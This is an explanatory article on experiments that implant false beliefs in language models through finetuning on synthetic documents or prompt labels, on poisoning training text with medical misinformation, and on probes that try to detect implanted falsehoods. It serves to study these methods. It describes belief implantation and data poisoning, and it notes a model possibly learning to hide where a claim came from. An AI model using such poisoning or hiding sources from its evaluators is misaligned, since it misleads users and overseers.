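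| Before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022 | Reports that he joined |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical facts that conflict with the claim on inspection |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Basic physics |

A model can repeat a claim without believing it, so researchers measured belief depth, or how far an implanted belief behaves like knowledge from ordinary training. One false claim they implanted was that bakers usually make cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is about 350°F. To test whether the model applied this belief more generally, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, advise on safety in commercial kitchens, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. None of these tasks mentions the claim, but the right oven temperature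 affects every answer.

The model applied most of the implanted claims in such tasks. It also gave matching answers to direct questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English. The belief in a different law of gravity affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. A model trained on 40,000 paraphrases of one text instead of varied documents answered direct questions about as well, but it applied the claim much less in indirect ones.

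### Challenging the belief

Slocum and colleagues next tried to talk the model out of its beliefs. They told it, "You were just finetuned on something false", and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. This lowered belief only slightly. In other tests, they asked the model to find what was false in a text that contained the claim, or had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim for four turns. Most of the implanted beliefs persisted, and the model often responded to Claude with arguments for the claim, citing details from the documents.

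The same claims were much less durable when the researchers put them only in the model's instructions. The model acted on them in ordinary tasks but often dropped them when challenged. A third method, which edits the weights thought to store a particular fact, did badly on nearly every test.

Longer reasoning didn't help much either. Slocum and colleagues implanted six of the claims in a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, and had it reason for up to 1,200 tokens, after which it only repeated itself. They told it to consider whether its knowledge was reliable and consistent with everything else it knew. It changed its position while reasoning in at most 10 percent of cases. When it did, it usually moved towards the truth on egregious claims but towards the falsehood on more plausible ones. On the question about cakes, it recalled that 350°F is common advice and still chose 450°F. Slocum and colleagues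 suggest that training in reasoning gives models little incentive to question deeply held beliefs, so a model trained to question them might do better.

Researchers also looked for signs of disbelief in the models' activations. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements classed most implanted claims as true, and the facts they had replaced as false. In a stricter test, researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model and trained probes specifically to separate truths from implanted falsehoods on other topics. These probes identified most of the falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the training data ends and three of the five about earlier events.

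The successful probes may have detected word choice rather than disbelief. Slocum and colleagues found that the invented documents contain more words for surprise than ordinary web text does.

The model's own attempts to find the implanted claim had the same weakness. When the researchers left out the marker and the web texts, the model could sometimes name the claim when told it had recently learned something false, but it did so about equally often when told it had learned something true. It was reporting a topic that had become prominent in its processing, without judging whether the claim was true. When the researchers included the marker and the web texts, the model could rarely name the claim.

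Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of each training document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. If asked, the model could easily tell from the notice that a document was unreliable. But training on these documents still implanted all but the egregious claims about as well as training on documents without the notice. The model was like the readers who remembered that the closet was empty and still blamed the paint and gas for the fire, except that it received the correction together with the claim.

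### Why the law of gravity was harder to change

The egregiously false claims were the least firmly implanted. A model implanted with the inverse-cube law used it to solve physics problems, but often identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The model still had enough knowledge to reject the false law, and the wording of the task affected whether it used that knowledge or the law.

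A likely reason is that a falsehood is exposed by its conflicts with other knowledge, and a false law of gravity conflicts with a great deal. Under the real law, the pull falls with the square of the distance, and the time T that a planet takes to circle the sun grows with its distance r as

T ∝ r^1.5

Under an inverse-cube law it would grow as

T ∝ r²

Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the sun as the Earth is. If the Earth's year stays the same, the real law gives Jupiter a year of 11.9 Earth years, which matches observation, while the inverse-cube law gives 27. A model that knows the length of Jupiter's year can therefore detect the false law by comparing that length with the law's prediction. The model can't check the claim about Indonesia in this way, because its training data ends before the event.

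Slocum and colleagues found some support for this explanation. The probability the original model gave a false claim in multiple-choice questions predicted fairly well how successfully they could implant it, accounting for about 60 percent of the variation on most of their measures. The egregious claims also needed more varied documents. Belief in one of them fell from 80 to 50 percent when the model trained repeatedly on 2,000 documents instead of once on 40,000.

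But basic facts also appear very often in a model's training data. The real law of gravity may be hard to replace because so much else depends on it, or just because it appears in so many texts. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare facts that appear equally often but differ in how much depends on them.

### Believing whatever is in the prompt

A model can notice that a false belief conflicts with its other knowledge only if it compares the two, and training can discourage that comparison. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to believe any claim placed between two special labels in its instructions. The training documents covered thousands of false claims, and each document began with its claim between the labels. The researchers then tested the model on claims it had never seen.

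An answer counted as showing belief if it acted on the claim without citing the instructions as the source. On simple questions, 9 percent of the original model's answers did so, compared with 65 percent after training on 100 claims and 86 percent after training on 10,000. The test claims came from the same generator as the training claims, which probably made the task easier. On some indirect questions, the trained model scored nearly as high as models trained on documents about the one claim being tested, but it gave up the claim more easily when a user said that authoritative sources contradicted it.

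Sutradhar and Roger also translated activations partway through the network into words, and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. When the original model processed a false claim, these words were prominent. In a model trained on documents about one false claim, they faded for that claim but remained for others. In the new model, they nearly disappeared for any claim between the labels.

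The new model had never read documents supporting the test claims, so whatever it knew against them was presumably still in its weights. But it had learned to wrongly trust a source, and this seems to have kept it from using what it knew to question the source's claims. Even if the model doesn't describe a claim as false, it may not believe it. Sutradhar and Roger also trained a version rewarded for following the claim without naming its source. They warn that this makes their main measure harder to trust, because the model may have learned only to hide where the claim came from.

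In their comparison, training a model to believe one falsehood also appeared to weaken its judgement of others. They asked each model whether various things were real or fictional. Models trained on documents about one false claim became worse at telling real things from invented ones, while the new model kept most of this ability.

### Late additions and false foundations

All these falsehoods were added late to models that were mostly accurate. Llama 3.3 first learned from about 15 trillion tokens of text, 750,000 times the 20 million tokens in the invented documents. Its knowledge of tides, orbits and spacecraft came from writers who knew the real law of gravity. If it had learned an inverse-cube law from the start, along with consequences adjusted to fit, it would have learned much less that contradicted the false law.

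Slocum and colleagues' results suggest that a model would find it harder to detect a flaw in its own foundational beliefs, since the falsehoods that conflicted least with the model's other knowledge were the hardest to expose. But false foundational beliefs also lead to false predictions, and a model that received accurate observations might notice the errors. The experiments can't show which effect would be stronger. Slocum and colleagues also implanted isolated claims, and they acknowledge that a connected system of beliefs might behave differently.

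In a closer test in 2025, Daniel Alber and colleagues trained language models from scratch on text corrupted with medical misinformation, replacing as little as 0.001 percent of it. The corrupted models gave harmful answers more often than uncorrupted ones but did as well on standard medical tests, which shows that such tests can miss errors learned in the main training. But nearly all the training text was still sound, so the misinformation wasn't a foundation for the rest of what the models learned. The researchers also measured how often the models repeated the misinformation, not whether they could recognise it as false.

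Another approach is to remove text instead of falsifying it. Also in 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered material relevant to biological weapons out of the training text and trained models from scratch on the rest. The models lacked that knowledge and were slow to acquire it in later training. However, they had no false belief in its place.

Models trained only on old texts come closer to having false foundational beliefs, because past writers sincerely believed their mistakes and worked out the consequences. Researchers in Zurich and Cologne have built such models, with cutoff dates as early as 1913, mainly to study the past. Nearly all the writers a 1913 model learned geology from would have assumed that the continents don't move. Someone could show the model the matching magnetic stripes on either side of the mid-ocean ridges, which scientists discovered decades later, and see whether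 its answers began to cast doubt on the stripes or on the idea that continents are fixed.

None of this work settles whether a language model can detect a false foundational belief. The test with old texts would also need careful controls. The training data might contain the right answer, either because Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that continents drift or because a few modern texts had the wrong date. If the model failed, it might be bad at reasoning because there is much less text from before 1913. A model of the same size, trained on the same amount of modern text, would help rule that out if it could reason correctly from equally unfamiliar evidence.
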